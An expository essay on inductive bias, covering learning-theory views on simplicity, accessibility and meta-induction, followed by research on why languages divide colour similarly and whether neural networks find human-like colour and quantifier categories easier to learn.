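Their argument depends on whether simplicity is a property of a single hypothesis or of a whole class. Classical learning theory has theorems about the simplicity of a class, measured by its capacity to fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is small, a hypothesis that does well on the training data will probably do about as well on new data from the same source. The individual hypotheses need not be simple. A hundred random speckle patterns on the colour grid have the same guarantee as a hundred neat blocks, because the guarantee depends only on the number of patterns. Conversely, the curves sin(αx) differ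 only in the number α, yet as a class they have unlimited capacity.

This theory does not explain the success of large networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of training images with random ones. Standard networks still learned the training set almost perfectly, so the class of functions available to them was clearly not simple. With the true labels, the same networks did well on new images. Many researchers therefore suppose that training picks out a simple function from the huge number that fit the training data.

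Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual function to good predictions without a further assumption about the problem. In their view, guarantees like the one Goldblum and colleagues used also need such an assumption. The formula holds for any prior fixed in advance, but it gives a useful number only if the functions that fit the data have short descriptions under that prior, which depends on the data. The experiments are still evidence that many real datasets have this property, but "networks generalise because they prefer simple functions" is an incomplete explanation without an account of why simple functions fit the world.

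One answer is that the world is simple, but Sterkenburg and colleagues find this too sweeping to explain much. They are more interested in the idea that people make the data simple by how they choose, measure and organise it. This is plausible for labelled images. The labels in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, include "bird", "cat" and "truck", categories that people already find easy to learn. A network that does well on them has a bias that suits not only the world but also human categories.

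Ebtekar and colleagues think that class-based theory has the same gap. They ask for a function on the numbers 0 to 18 that returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which predicts 0 for 0. The function x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19, also fits all three points but predicts 9 for 0. Each function belongs to a class of 361 functions, so class size gives no reason to choose one over the other. Learning theory favours a small class but doesn't determine which one.

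They propose to replace simplicity with accessibility. A predictor is accessible if a short program can produce it, given what the learner already knows. For instance, the text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with a copy on the shelf needs only the title to retrieve it. In their version of Solomonoff's prior, programs can consult a store q that holds everything the learner knows, including any programming languages. If the store contains a better language, a short pointer retrieves it, so the choice of original language matters much less.

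They then prove a limit on how far any rival can do better. Measure each predictor's loss in bits, as for the compressed labels above. For any data x and any rival predictor with code p,

loss of the universal predictor − loss of the rival ≤ information that p contains about x beyond what is in q + a constant.

A rival can outperform the learner by a large margin only if its code already contains information about the answers that the learner lacks. No short program can create such information, even using random numbers.

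This is a good reply to anyone who asks why the learner did not use some other available method. It does not show that the predictions will be right, since the universal predictor and all its accessible alternatives do badly on coin tosses. No computer can run the universal predictor, and Ebtekar and colleagues describe as preliminary the evidence that current AI systems approximate it. Accessibility also differs between learners. "Green" is more accessible than "grue" to an English speaker, but less accessible to someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen".

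### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the no-free-lunch theorems treat a learning method as a function of the data alone. Many standard methods also take a model, meaning the set of hypotheses to consider or a prior over them. The user has to supply this model, which contains the bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald can therefore ask whether a method makes good use of whatever model it receives, without searching for a universal bias.

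Often it provably does. One common method picks the hypothesis on a given list that makes the fewest errors on the training data. If there are N hypotheses and n examples, drawn independently from the same source, its expected error on new draws exceeds that of the best hypothesis on the list by at most

√(ln N / 2n).

The bound is 7.4 percentage points for a learner who considers only the 56,196 blocks on the colour grid and hears 1,000 randomly chosen speakers each say whether a new word applies to a randomly chosen chip. It holds even if the speakers disagree. If the word's actual range looks nothing like a block, the learner will still come close to the best block, but even that block will predict the word's use poorly.

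The opposite method, which picks the hypothesis with the most errors, comes equally close to the worst one on the list. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that the two methods are not equally justified. They say the same of cross-validation, which keeps the learning method that predicts hidden data best, and anti-cross-validation, which keeps the one that predicts it worst. Their conclusion is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems. If labels are coin tosses over a very large set of inputs, the best and worst hypotheses on a modest list are both wrong about half the time, so it hardly matters which one a method picks.

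Results like this let engineers use data to choose between biases. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone tests 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples and keeps the best, its measured error will be within 3.4 percentage points of its true error with over 99% probability. Again, the examples must come from the same source as the future cases.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald connect their view to a reply that some philosophers make to Hume. Every inference from past to future needs some assumption, but these inferences need not all share the same one, such as "nature is uniform". A botanist and an economist can each defend the assumptions of their own field. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that this does not defeat scepticism, because each assumption rests on earlier inferences with assumptions of their own. They also note that method and model are hard to separate in deep learning,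 where the user has no explicit list of hypotheses to inspect and defend.

### Evolution and past success

The American philosopher W. V. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, traces people's success in generalising to an innate sense of which things are alike, a bias they did not choose. He was responding partly to Goodman's example of the emeralds. People expect the next emerald to be green because green things look alike to them and grue things do not. *Natural kind*, an encyclopedia article, quotes him as saying that a standard of similarity must in some sense be innate. Even forming a habit requires a learner to treat a new occasion as similar to an earlier one.

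In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine says that natural selection is presumably why this sense of similarity fits the world, so far as it does. He adds that people revise their standards of similarity as they grow up, and that science eventually replaces those standards with others based on theory. For instance, biologists class whales with mammals, although whales look more like fish.

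Selection favours biases that are useful, whether or not they match the structure that science finds. Quine's example is colour, which he thought dominates people's innate sense of similarity and helps them find food but counts for little in physical theory. On this account, human colour categories could be well justified for people and still be a poor starting point for a physicist or a machine with other tasks.

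The appeal to evolution also assumes that induction works, since biologists used induction to establish the theory of evolution. Quine accepted this. He was trying to explain the success of human induction from within science, not to persuade a sceptic.

Ebtekar and colleagues use a toy model to show that selection cannot create a useful bias from nothing. The model has an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. Every day one number comes up, and only creatures that return it unchanged survive. On the first three days the numbers are 4, 8 and 11. If the population began with every possible function in equal proportions, only one survivor in 19 returns a new number unchanged on the fourth day, the same rate as random guessing. The survivors all return 4, 8 and 11 unchanged, but their answers to other numbers are as varied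 as they were before selection.

The same calculation applies to a learner that learns from past problems. If all sequences of problems count equally, every possible function is equally likely to be the next target, however many problems the learner has solved. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that real evolution did not start from a uniform population. Molecules form simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones, so simple functions were common from the start, and selection could build on that bias.

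The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has tried to justify relying on past success without assuming anything about the world. His proposal, meta-induction, applies induction to prediction methods instead of events. A meta-inductive learner tracks how well the available methods have done and gives more weight to the successful ones.

Such learners have guarantees. In one version that Ebtekar and colleagues describe, the learner averages the probabilities that several methods assign to the whole sequence of events. With eight methods and equal weights, its probability for the sequence is at least one eighth of the best method's. Its total loss is therefore at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits higher than the best method's, whatever the sequence's length or contents.

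Wolpert accepts that guarantees of this kind exist but denies that they solve Hume's problem. Averaged over all targets, the expected error on the next yes-or-no case is still one half for every method, including meta-induction. The two results are compatible because the guarantee is about how methods compare on the same sequence, while the theorem is about each method's average over all targets. On coin tosses, the learner keeps up with the best method only because no method can be expected to beat chance. Wolpert adds that, under conventional Bayesian decision theory, such a guarantee is no reason to prefer a method.

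In his reply to Wolpert, *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, Schurz says that imitating the most successful method so far is not always optimal. If two methods alternate so that whichever is in the lead always gets the next case wrong, each can be right half the time while the imitator is nearly always wrong. This is a reason to weight methods instead of copying one.

They also disagree about which prior is neutral. Schurz prefers one that treats every overall frequency of 1s as equally likely. After ten 1s in a row, this prior gives another 1 a probability of 11/12, whereas a prior that treats every pattern of 0s and 1s as equally likely still gives it 1/2. Wolpert objects that statistical physics relies on equal weights for patterns and that thousands of experiments support it. That record supports the choice for the systems that physicists study, but appealing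 to it already means trusting an assumption because it has worked.

Meta-induction is a sensible policy for someone who has several methods and does not know which to trust. But if none of those methods fits the problem, it cannot supply one that does. Past success is evidence for a bias only to someone who already expects future problems to resemble past ones.

### Compact categories and human ones

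A general preference for short descriptions would exclude almost all of the 2^320 possible words for the coloured chips. The remaining words would mostly name compact regions, as human colour words tend to do. This might explain why no known language has a word for a random scatter of chips.

But a preference for simplicity would not explain where the boundaries fall. Suppose a language divides the 40 hues into five equal categories of eight neighbouring hues. The first category can begin at any of eight positions before the pattern repeats, and three bits are enough to state which, so all eight divisions have equally short descriptions, whether a boundary falls between green and blue or through the middle of green. A learner with no preference beyond simplicity in this code would have no reason to choose the human division.

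Describing the chips by their CIELAB coordinates would break the tie. Neighbouring chips are not all the same distance apart in that space, so some divisions would group similar colours better than others. But the learner's preference would then depend on human vision, which CIELAB approximates, as well as on simplicity. If unrelated languages put their colour boundaries in similar places, the explanation has to include how people see colours, or some other influence that the plain grid leaves out.

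## Why do languages divide colour in similar ways?

Speakers of unrelated languages tend to put colour boundaries in similar places, although some languages have only two or three basic colour words and others have eleven. Researchers attribute this similarity to the shape of human colour space, to the usefulness of words in conversation, or to both, but they also have to explain why the similarity is incomplete.

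### Berlin and Kay's pattern

Before Berlin and Kay proposed in 1969 that languages draw on a common stock of eleven colour categories, they asked each speaker for the basic colour terms of their language, the smallest set of simple words that could name any colour. According to Kay and Cook, the speaker then looked at the whole palette through a clear sheet, marked with a grease pencil every chip that a given term could name, and then picked out the best examples of each term.

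Berlin and Kay concluded that languages also acquire these categories in a partly fixed order. In a language with two colour terms, one covers white, red and yellow, and the other covers black, green and blue. The next term to appear separates the warm colours from white. Terms for green and yellow follow, then blue, then brown, and finally purple, pink, orange and grey. A language with a word for blue should therefore have a word for red, though it may have a word for red without one for blue. A 2009 revision keeps the main outline but allows the middle stages to occur in several orders.

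Berlin and Kay had compared the languages by eye. The anthropologist John Lucy objected that the investigator then decides which colour each category counts as, and so may create the universals. Kay and Regier replaced inspection with a calculation on the World Color Survey, which Baronchelli, Loreto and Puglisi (2015), in *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals*, set out. Kay and Regier represented each colour term by its most typical point in CIELAB. For every term c in one language l, they found the nearest term c* in another language l* and measured the distance. Adding up over all terms and all pairs of languages gives the dispersion:

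D = Σ over l, l* Σ over c in l [min over c* in l* of distance(c, c*)]

They then built 1,000 artificial surveys by shifting each language's naming pattern a random distance around the hue circle. A shift preserves the number of terms and their arrangement but moves the boundaries. The real survey had a smaller D than every artificial one, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the effect is modest, since the artificial surveys were on average 1.14 times as dispersed as the real one.

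Speakers' choices of best examples agree across languages even more closely than the typical points do. Speakers also group colours in fairly uniform ways. Jäger (2010), in *The semantics of color terms*, worked out how each speaker in the survey grouped white, black, red, yellow, green and blue. Of the 203 possible groupings, two account for two thirds of the speakers. In the most common, used by 41.9% of speakers, green and blue share a word and the other four colours have one each. Another 25.2% of speakers have a separate word for each of the six.

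### The relativist challenge

Relativists argue that colour boundaries are conventions that children learn with their language and that could have been different. Their best-known example is Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea. *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* (Jraissati and Douven, 2017) describes one Berinmo category as covering most of what English speakers call green and blue, and another as covering parts of green, yellow and orange. The psychologist Debi Roberson and colleagues tested how speakers named and remembered colours. Berinmo speakers were better at telling colours apart in memory across their own boundary than across the English boundary between green and blue, while English speakers showed the opposite pattern.

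Kay and Cook reply that systematic comparison with the survey refutes the claim that Berinmo breaks the universal pattern, though they concede that a small number of other languages do break it. Kay helped to found the universalist programme, so he is not a neutral judge, but a systematic comparison is better evidence than competing impressions of a single language. The comparison does not address the memory experiments. Even if colour boundaries tend to fall in the same places around the world, learning them could still affect how people remember colours.

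Speakers of the same language also differ. Kay and Cook report that a few colour-naming patterns recur across many languages, but that in most languages, speakers don't all use the same one. The shades people choose as the best examples of red, yellow, green and blue vary much more between speakers of one language than the average choices vary between languages.

Jäger found no clear line between possible and impossible systems. About 87% of speakers had a system that the universalists' later scheme permits. However, the scheme excludes the fifth most common system, which groups white with yellow and green with blue. This system occurs 61 times, among speakers of the Amazonian language Pirahã and others, and is more common than several permitted systems. Frequencies fall smoothly from the most common system to the rarest, so a theory of colour naming has to explain a strong tendency rather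 than a strict rule.

### Convex categories

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural categories are convex, meaning that they contain every point lying between any two of their members. In CIELAB coordinates, for example, the point halfway between a red at (50, 40, 0) and an equally light green at (50, −40, 0) is a medium grey at (50, 0, 0). A convex category that contains the red and the green must also contain the grey, so a word for "red or green, but not grey" would violate the proposal.

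Jäger tested the idea on the survey data in *Natural Color Categories Are Convex Sets* (2010) and concluded that the data support it. Individual speakers' answers are very noisy, so he first looked for the main patterns in how people apply terms to chips. Fifteen patterns accounted for 91.6% of the variation. He rebuilt each speaker's categories from these patterns alone and assigned every chip to the category that fitted it best. This cleaning used only the names people gave, not the positions of the chips in CIELAB, so it did not assume convexity. But because it drew on patterns common to many languages, it may have removed some real peculiarities along with the noise.

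Next, he separated each pair of categories with a flat boundary in CIELAB, placed to misclassify as few chips as possible. Six categories need 15 such boundaries. The region on a category's side of all its boundaries is always convex. On average, 93.7% of the chips fell in the correct region.

Since the figure is below 100%, convexity holds only approximately. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) recommends measuring such properties by degree, to show how far an apparent exception departs from the rule. It also notes that linguists still dispute whether any universal is without exceptions.

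Convexity rules out categories made of randomly scattered colours but still allows many different ways of dividing colour. Imagine colours arranged in a disc, with hue running around the edge. Any slice narrower than half the disc is convex, wherever it starts. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) therefore suggest that convexity may be necessary for human-like colour categories but not sufficient.

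### An uneven colour space

Colour space has an irregular shape. Jraissati and Douven describe bumps where vivid reds and yellows lie far from grey, and dents among the greens and blues, which never become as saturated. They attribute the difference to the receptors in the retina, which make people more sensitive to some parts of the spectrum than to others.

Regier, Kay and Khetarpal (2007), in *Color naming reflects optimal partitions of color space*, built an explanation on this unevenness. They thought that existing data challenged both of the usual views, the one that organises categories around universal best examples and the one that defines them by conventional boundaries. They proposed instead that categories tend to group similar colours together and keep dissimilar ones apart, as far as the shape of the space allows. The similarity of two chips x and y is

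sim(x, y) = exp(−0.001 × distance²)

with distance measured in CIELAB. The well-formedness W of a set of categories adds up sim(x, y) for every pair of chips in the same category, and 1 − sim(x, y) for every pair in different categories. Two chips 10 units apart have a similarity of 0.90, so they add 0.90 if they share a category and 0.10 if they do not. At 50 units the similarity is 0.08, and separating the chips is much better. The two options are equal at about 26 units.

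Regier and colleagues had a computer sort the 330 chips at random into three, four, five or six categories, then move chips one at a time to raise W until no move raised it further. They repeated this from 20 random starting points and kept the best result for each number of categories. These results closely resembled the colour systems of some real languages, but the systems of many other languages did not look very similar to them.

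The researchers used a rotation test to check languages that differ from the computed optimum. They shifted a language's whole naming pattern along the 40 hue columns of the grid and recalculated W after each shift. The shifts often lowered W, which would not happen if colour space were perfectly symmetrical around the hue circle. This is better evidence than a resemblance to the optimum, because the test compares each language with shifted versions of itself.

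The theory takes the number of categories as given, and it works less well when that number is large. Jraissati and Douven applied the same criterion to eleven categories and compared the result with the colour words of French speakers. The computed system had no red category and split the red chips between an orange category and a dark purple one. It also had separate categories for cyan and teal, which French speakers divide between *vert* and *bleu*. Even with three categories, their search found black, white and yellow-green more often than black, white and red, though the yellow-green system scored only slightly lower. Jraissati and Douven suggest that other criteria begin to matter as colour vocabularies grow.

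### The information bottleneck

*Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) replaces the fixed number of categories with a trade-off. In its model, a speaker wants to tell a listener about a colour but has only an approximate impression of it. The model represents this impression, the meaning m, as a bell curve in CIELAB centred on a chip. Its standard deviation is 8 units, a distance at which people can comfortably tell two colours apart. The speaker chooses a word w with probability q(w | m). The listener knows these probabilities and averages the meanings the word could express, weighting each by how probable it is.

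An efficient vocabulary minimises

F = I(M;W) − β I(W;U)

where M is the meaning, W the word and U the colour itself. The symbol I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one variable carries about another. I(M;W) is the complexity of the vocabulary, or how closely the choice of word depends on the speaker's meaning. I(W;U) is its accuracy, or how much the word tells the listener about the colour. The number β says how many bits of complexity one bit of accuracy is worth. This is the information bottleneck, a method that Tishby and colleagues published in 1999 for general use in data compression.

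To illustrate the trade-off, suppose there are four equally likely colours, paired as 1–2 and 3–4. Each meaning puts a probability of 0.7 on its own colour and 0.3 on its partner. If one word covers {1, 2} and another covers {3, 4}, the speaker's choice of word carries 1 bit of information. The word also tells the listener 1 bit about the colour, because it narrows the possibilities from four to two.

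The words {1, 3} and {2, 4} require the same number of bits, but a listener who hears the word for {1, 3} can only assign a probability of 0.35 to each of colours 1 and 3 and 0.15 to each of the others. This leaves 1.88 of the original 2 bits of uncertainty, so the word conveys about 0.12 bits. Four separate words require 2 bits and convey about 1.12 bits, because the listener still cannot be sure which member of the pair the speaker saw.

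| Words | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | F at β = 2 | F at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 1 | 1 | −1 | −9 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 1 | 0.12 | 0.76 | −0.19 |
| Four words | 2 | 1.12 | −0.24 | −9.19 |

Lower scores are better. A system with one word for {1, 2} and another for {3, 4} scores better than a single word when β exceeds 1. Using four words instead of two adds 1 bit of complexity and about 0.12 bits of accuracy, so the four-word system scores better than the two-word system only when β exceeds about 8.4.

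Inconsistent naming can score better than using either two or four words consistently. Suppose the speaker has four words but uses the partner's word one time in five. This requires 1.278 bits and conveys 1.042. At β = 7 the score is −6.016, which is better than −6 for two words and −5.831 for four words used consistently. Zaslavsky and colleagues prove more generally that, unless β is infinite, efficient categories have soft edges, where speakers sometimes use one word and sometimes another. Real speakers do this too, and theories that assign each chip to exactly one category cannot explain it.

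To test the theory, Zaslavsky and colleagues found the value of β at which each language comes closest to the best possible score, F*. The language's deviation from the optimum is

ε = (F − F*) / β

Dividing by β expresses the shortfall in bits of accuracy. In the small case, grouping the colours as {1, 2} and {3, 4} gives a deviation of zero, while grouping them as {1, 3} and {2, 4} gives 0.88 bits. The surveyed languages and English deviated by 0.18 bits on average, with an average β of 1.03. A β so close to 1 means that speakers accept more complexity only when it brings a nearly equal gain in accuracy. In the small case, distinguishing the two pairs meets this condition because nobody confuses a colour from one pair with a colour from the other.

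Zaslavsky and colleagues repeated the rotation test to check whether any sensible vocabulary would have a low deviation. They compared each language with 39 versions of itself, one for every possible shift along the hue columns. The real version achieved a better trade-off than all 39 shifted versions for 93% of the languages, and a better one than most of them for the remaining 7%. In *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*, an independent implementation of the model also placed the survey's languages close to the theoretical limit, at the end where vocabularies are simple.

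The computed vocabularies also resemble real ones. Zaslavsky and colleagues measured the difference on a scale where 0 means identical. For the full pattern of naming, including disagreement between speakers, the average difference was 0.18 for the information bottleneck and 0.47 for an earlier model that measures complexity by counting words. When the researchers kept only the most common word for each chip, the two models did about equally well, at 0.31 and 0.32. So the information bottleneck's main advantage is predicting where speakers disagree.

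The model also offers an explanation for Berlin and Kay's sequence. As β rises from 1, the best vocabulary gains categories at certain critical values. A new category is weak at first, with other words still more common for the colour chips it covers. Agarabi and Dyimini have similar systems of six main categories and nearly the same β. Dyimini speakers have a well-established word for blue, while Agarabi speakers agree less on theirs, as the model predicts for a language at an earlier point.

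The predicted order contains one clear mistake. In the model a yellow category appears first, followed by black, white and red, but the simplest vocabularies in the survey have categories for black, white and red and no dominant yellow. Zaslavsky and colleagues suggest that these languages may be reasonably efficient without being optimal. This may be true, but it weakens the claim that vocabularies follow the computed path as they grow. English fits fairly well, though its pink category appears later in the model than it should.

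Efficiency may also explain why colour categories are convex. Skinner (2025), in *Convexity is a Fundamental Feature of Efficient Semantic Compression in Probability Spaces*, developed a measure of convexity for soft categories and applied it to real vocabularies, optimal ones and shuffled versions of both. Convexity predicted a vocabulary's distance from the optimum better than accuracy or complexity did. However, the shuffling reassigned naming patterns among the colour chips, so neighbouring chips no longer tended to share names, which destroyed convexity and efficiency together. The result therefore links the two properties but does not show that human categories are more efficient than other convex ones.

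### Communicative need

People talk about some colours more often than others, and an efficient vocabulary should be more precise about those they mention most. Zaslavsky and colleagues had no direct record of how often speakers need to refer to each colour, so they estimated it from the naming data, using a method that assumes as little as possible beyond what the words imply. They averaged the results into one distribution for all languages. When they instead assumed equal need for every colour, the average deviation rose from 0.18 to 0.24 bits, and the difference between real and computed naming patterns rose from 0.18 to 0.39.

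Much of the close resemblance thus depends on needs that the researchers inferred from vocabularies. They guarded against overfitting by testing each language with needs estimated from other languages. Some circularity remains, because a pattern that all the languages share for some other reason could still affect the estimates.

Gibson, Futrell and colleagues (2017), in *Color naming across languages reflects color use*, put more weight on what people need to talk about. They found that speakers of all 110 languages in the survey can communicate about warm colours (reds and yellows) more precisely than about cool ones (greens and blues). They measured precision by surprisal, which is low when a listener can easily guess the colour chip from the word. If a word covers eight equally likely chips, the surprisal is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and if it covers 32, it is 5 bits. They also found that objects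 in photographs tend to be warm-coloured and backgrounds cool-coloured. Since people talk more about objects than backgrounds, they argued, vocabularies have adapted to a greater need for warm colours.

*Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018), by Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, offers a different explanation of the same facts. For each language, they made an artificial vocabulary with the same number of terms by grouping chips that lie close together in CIELAB. These vocabularies were also more precise for warm colours, although need played no part in making them. When the researchers weighted colours by their frequency in the photographed objects, each chip's average surprisal in the artificial vocabularies correlated at 0.73 with its average in the real ones. The object colours also tended to be those furthest from grey, with a correlation of 0.49.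 Vivid colours attract attention, which may be why useful objects often have them. Uneven perception could therefore produce both the precise words for warm colours and the apparent need for them.

Zaslavsky and colleagues nevertheless found signs of need by another route. For any vocabulary there is a distribution of needs under which it conveys the most information possible. Under that distribution, the probability p(c) and surprisal S(c) of a colour c satisfy

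−log p(c) = S(c) + constant

so a colour that people need twice as often should have a surprisal 1 bit lower. The frequencies from the photographs came close to this rule when combined with the real vocabularies, with a correlation of 0.83 and a slope near 1. Needs derived from the artificial, purely perceptual vocabularies gave a correlation of only 0.32.

The formula for surprisal already contains the needs, which makes the figure of 0.83 less impressive than it looks. The same is true of 0.32, however, so the gap between them is informative. The photographs are independent of colour words, but they show the colours of objects, not how often people mention them. The evidence supports some influence of need beyond perception, but gives less support to the idea that people have a special need for warm colours. When Zaslavsky and colleagues inferred needs from the real vocabularies, light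 and dark were the most needed, and the warm colours no longer had a clear advantage in precision.

### History

Languages with the same number of colour terms differ more than they would if perception and need fully determined colour words. Baronchelli and colleagues use simulations to show how chance events in a language's past could sustain these differences. In their Category Game, a population of artificial speakers starts without any colour words. Each hue is a point on a line from 0 to 1. In each round, two speakers see a few hues, one names a hue, and the other guesses which it is. Both then adjust their words according to whether the guess was right. The only human trait built into the model is the smallest difference in hue that people can notice, which varies along the spectrum and sets the minimum distance between hues in a round.

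Each population settles on a shared system, usually of 5 to 25 categories, with at least 90% overlap between speakers. Boundaries that arise early by accident tend to persist, so the systems differ between populations. Across many populations, however, they cluster about as much as the surveyed languages do. This match depends on the human pattern of noticeable differences, and many artificial patterns do not produce it.

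This would explain why the resemblance between languages is statistical. A weak perceptual bias affects every population, but a population's history can take its colour vocabulary far from the common pattern. The simulation covers only hue and does not show that real languages changed in this way. There is some evidence that vocabularies respond to circumstances. English colour words shifted from mostly describing brightness to mostly describing hue as dyeing and textile manufacture grew in the Middle English period. *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* reports that when people pass invented colour words from one learner to the next, the words also develop into systems like those in the survey.

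### What these explanations take as given

All of these explanations start from human perception. Regier and colleagues, Jäger, and Zaslavsky and colleagues measure distances in CIELAB, and the Category Game uses human thresholds for noticing a difference. Zaslavsky and colleagues note that only the space of meanings in their model is specific to colour. They simplify by treating perceptual uncertainty as equal everywhere in that space and in every direction. They list errors in the perceptual model among the possible reasons for the mismatch with English.

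Zaslavsky and colleagues also assume the same distribution of needs for all languages, and leave differences between cultures to later work. Differences in the trade-off parameter β then have to account for nearly all the variation between languages, even if some of it comes from differences in which colours people talk about.

Changing either assumption changes which categories are efficient. If a learner in the four-colour case confuses colour 1 with 3 and colour 2 with 4, the same formula favours the words {1, 3} and {2, 4} by exactly the margin it previously gave {1, 2} and {3, 4}. If the learner confuses the original pairs but nobody ever needs to mention colours 3 and 4, a single word for colours 1 and 2 is enough at the values of β that fit human languages.

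## Do neural networks favour human colour categories?

The usual explanations of colour naming rely on human eyes and human needs, and a neural network may have neither. Researchers have looked for human-like preferences in networks in two ways. Some teach networks artificial colour vocabularies and compare how well the networks learn each one. Others examine how networks trained for another purpose divide colours into categories.

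### Convex categories are easier to learn

Languages may have convex colour categories because such categories are easy to learn. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik tested this idea with neural networks in *Ease of learning explains semantic universals* (2020). They used networks because adults already know colour words, and if those words all name convex categories, adults may expect an invented word to do the same. A network with random starting weights has not learned any earlier words, and it can train on far more examples than a volunteer.

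They divided CIELAB into seven categories in many different ways and measured the degree of convexity of each category X:

|X| / |convex hull of X|

The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains X, and the bars stand for size. Suppose a category contains 50 reds and 50 greens, and its hull also contains 100 greyish colours between them. Its degree of convexity is 100/200, or 0.5. A category with no gaps or dents scores 1. A vocabulary's score is a weighted average of the scores of its seven categories.

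The learners were feed-forward networks, in which signals pass from input to output without loops. The researchers gave each network a fixed amount of training in predicting a colour's category from its coordinates, then tested it on colours it had not seen. Networks that learned more convex vocabularies were more accurate.

Convexity predicted accuracy even when the researchers controlled for whether a flat boundary could separate the categories, and it did so better than other simple geometric properties of the vocabularies. Without that control, the link between convexity and accuracy might have a trivial explanation, since each unit in such a network splits its input along a flat boundary and categories that a flat boundary can separate should suit the network.

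The result could explain why languages lack words for scattered collections of colours. It doesn't explain where the boundaries fall, because convexity alone doesn't determine them. *The Role of Naturalness in Concept Learning* compares natural colour concepts with unnatural ones that are also convex. It starts from the theory that natural concepts are the cells of an optimally divided similarity space, which resembles Regier and colleagues' account of colour naming. In two standard models of concept learning, the natural concepts were easier to learn. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik also cite a 2025 study by the philosopher Igor Douven, who extended their method to vocabularies that are all convex. He identified further features that distinguish natural vocabularies from unnatural ones and are associated with differences in learning.

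### Quantifiers as a check

If ease of learning shapes word meanings in general, it should also affect words other than colour terms. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik studied quantifiers, which are words and phrases such as "every", "few" and "at least four". Quantifier meanings depend on how many things belong to certain sets, so they don't involve a perceptual space.

Simple quantifiers in known languages tend to be monotone. If many people ride a heavy bike to work, then many people ride a bike to work, so a sentence with "many" stays true when the description becomes broader. "Few" works in the opposite direction. If few people ride a bike to work, then few people ride a heavy bike to work. "An even number of" is not monotone in either direction, because adding one cyclist can make the sentence true or false. Linguists have proposed that every simple quantifier is monotone or, like "exactly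 three", combines two monotone conditions.

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik trained recurrent networks, which read a scene one object at a time, to judge whether sentences with invented quantifiers were true. In 30 runs, the networks usually reached 95% accuracy sooner on a word meaning "at least 4" than on one meaning "at least 6 or at most 2". The same was true of "at most 3". This comparison does not isolate monotonicity, because "at least 6 or at most 2" is neither monotone nor convex, as it excludes 3, 4 and 5. Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld later tested a much wider range of quantifiers and found that the less monotone ones were harder to learn. Convex quantifiers that are not monotone, such as "between 3 and 6", fell in the middle.

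People show a similar but less clear pattern. In a large experiment that Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe, adults learned "at least 3" better than "between 3 and 6" or "an even number". The convex "between 3 and 6" had an advantage over "an even number" only after the researchers accounted for differences in learning strategies. Baboons, which had no vocabulary to bias them, learned monotone and convex rules equally well, and both more easily than rules that were neither.

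Conservativity, perhaps the most widely discussed universal about quantifiers, is the exception, since networks learned conservative and non-conservative quantifiers equally well. A quantifier is conservative if the truth of a sentence that uses it depends only on the things its noun names. "Every student passed" means the same as "every student is a student who passed", and nobody needs to check people who aren't students. A made-up quantifier, "equi", is not conservative. "Equi students are at the park" would mean that the number of students equals the number of people at the park, so checking it would require counting people at the park who aren't students. No known language has a simple quantifier like this.

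The input format may be partly responsible, because it treated the two sets in a sentence (here, the students and the people at the park) alike, whereas grammar gives the noun a special role. Adults who saw sentences such as "gleeb of the circles are red" learned "gleeb" more easily as "not all", which is conservative, than as "not only", which is not. An earlier experiment without the "of the" phrase found no such difference. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik suggest that conservativity comes from the way grammar builds sentences, not from a constraint on individual word meanings.

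The human experiments support that suggestion, but the suggestion also makes the general hypothesis harder to refute. If a universal that networks fail to favour can be attributed to grammar instead, only the universals they do favour count as evidence. Description length is a competing explanation. Quantifiers with any of these universal properties, including conservativity, have shorter descriptions on average in a suitable logical language. For monotonicity, though, ease of learning was a better predictor than description length.

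### What the input already contains

The main objection to the colour experiments is that the networks received CIELAB coordinates, which already reflect how similar colours look to people. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik measured convexity in the same coordinates, so their result shows that networks easily learn categories that are convex in the input they receive. These match the categories that are convex for people only because the input was CIELAB.

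A better test would keep the categories and change the coordinates. Rotating CIELAB or stretching one of its axes wouldn't be enough, because straight lines would stay straight and convex categories would stay convex. Replacing CIELAB with the X, Y and Z values from which it is calculated would bend the lines, but sometimes only slightly. For example, the midpoint between a red at (50, 40, 0) and a green at (50, −40, 0) is a neutral grey in CIELAB, but in X, Y and Z it is a grey with a faint red tint, whose CIELAB coordinates are (50, 5.5, 0). Like CIELAB, X, Y and Z also carry information about human vision.

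Giving the network each colour's spectrum, the amount of light at every wavelength, would make the input less dependent on human vision. The network could then distinguish lights that look identical to people but have different spectra. Researchers could teach it human colour vocabularies and rival vocabularies that are equally compact in terms of spectra. If it still learned the human ones faster, the explanation would have to be something other than human colour similarity built into the input. Otherwise, the advantage would depend on human vision.

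Giving every chip an arbitrary code would remove the similarities humans see between colours, but it would also leave the network with no basis for guessing the name of an unseen chip. As a related test, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik propose running models of efficient communication on a warped colour space to see whether they still predict convex categories.

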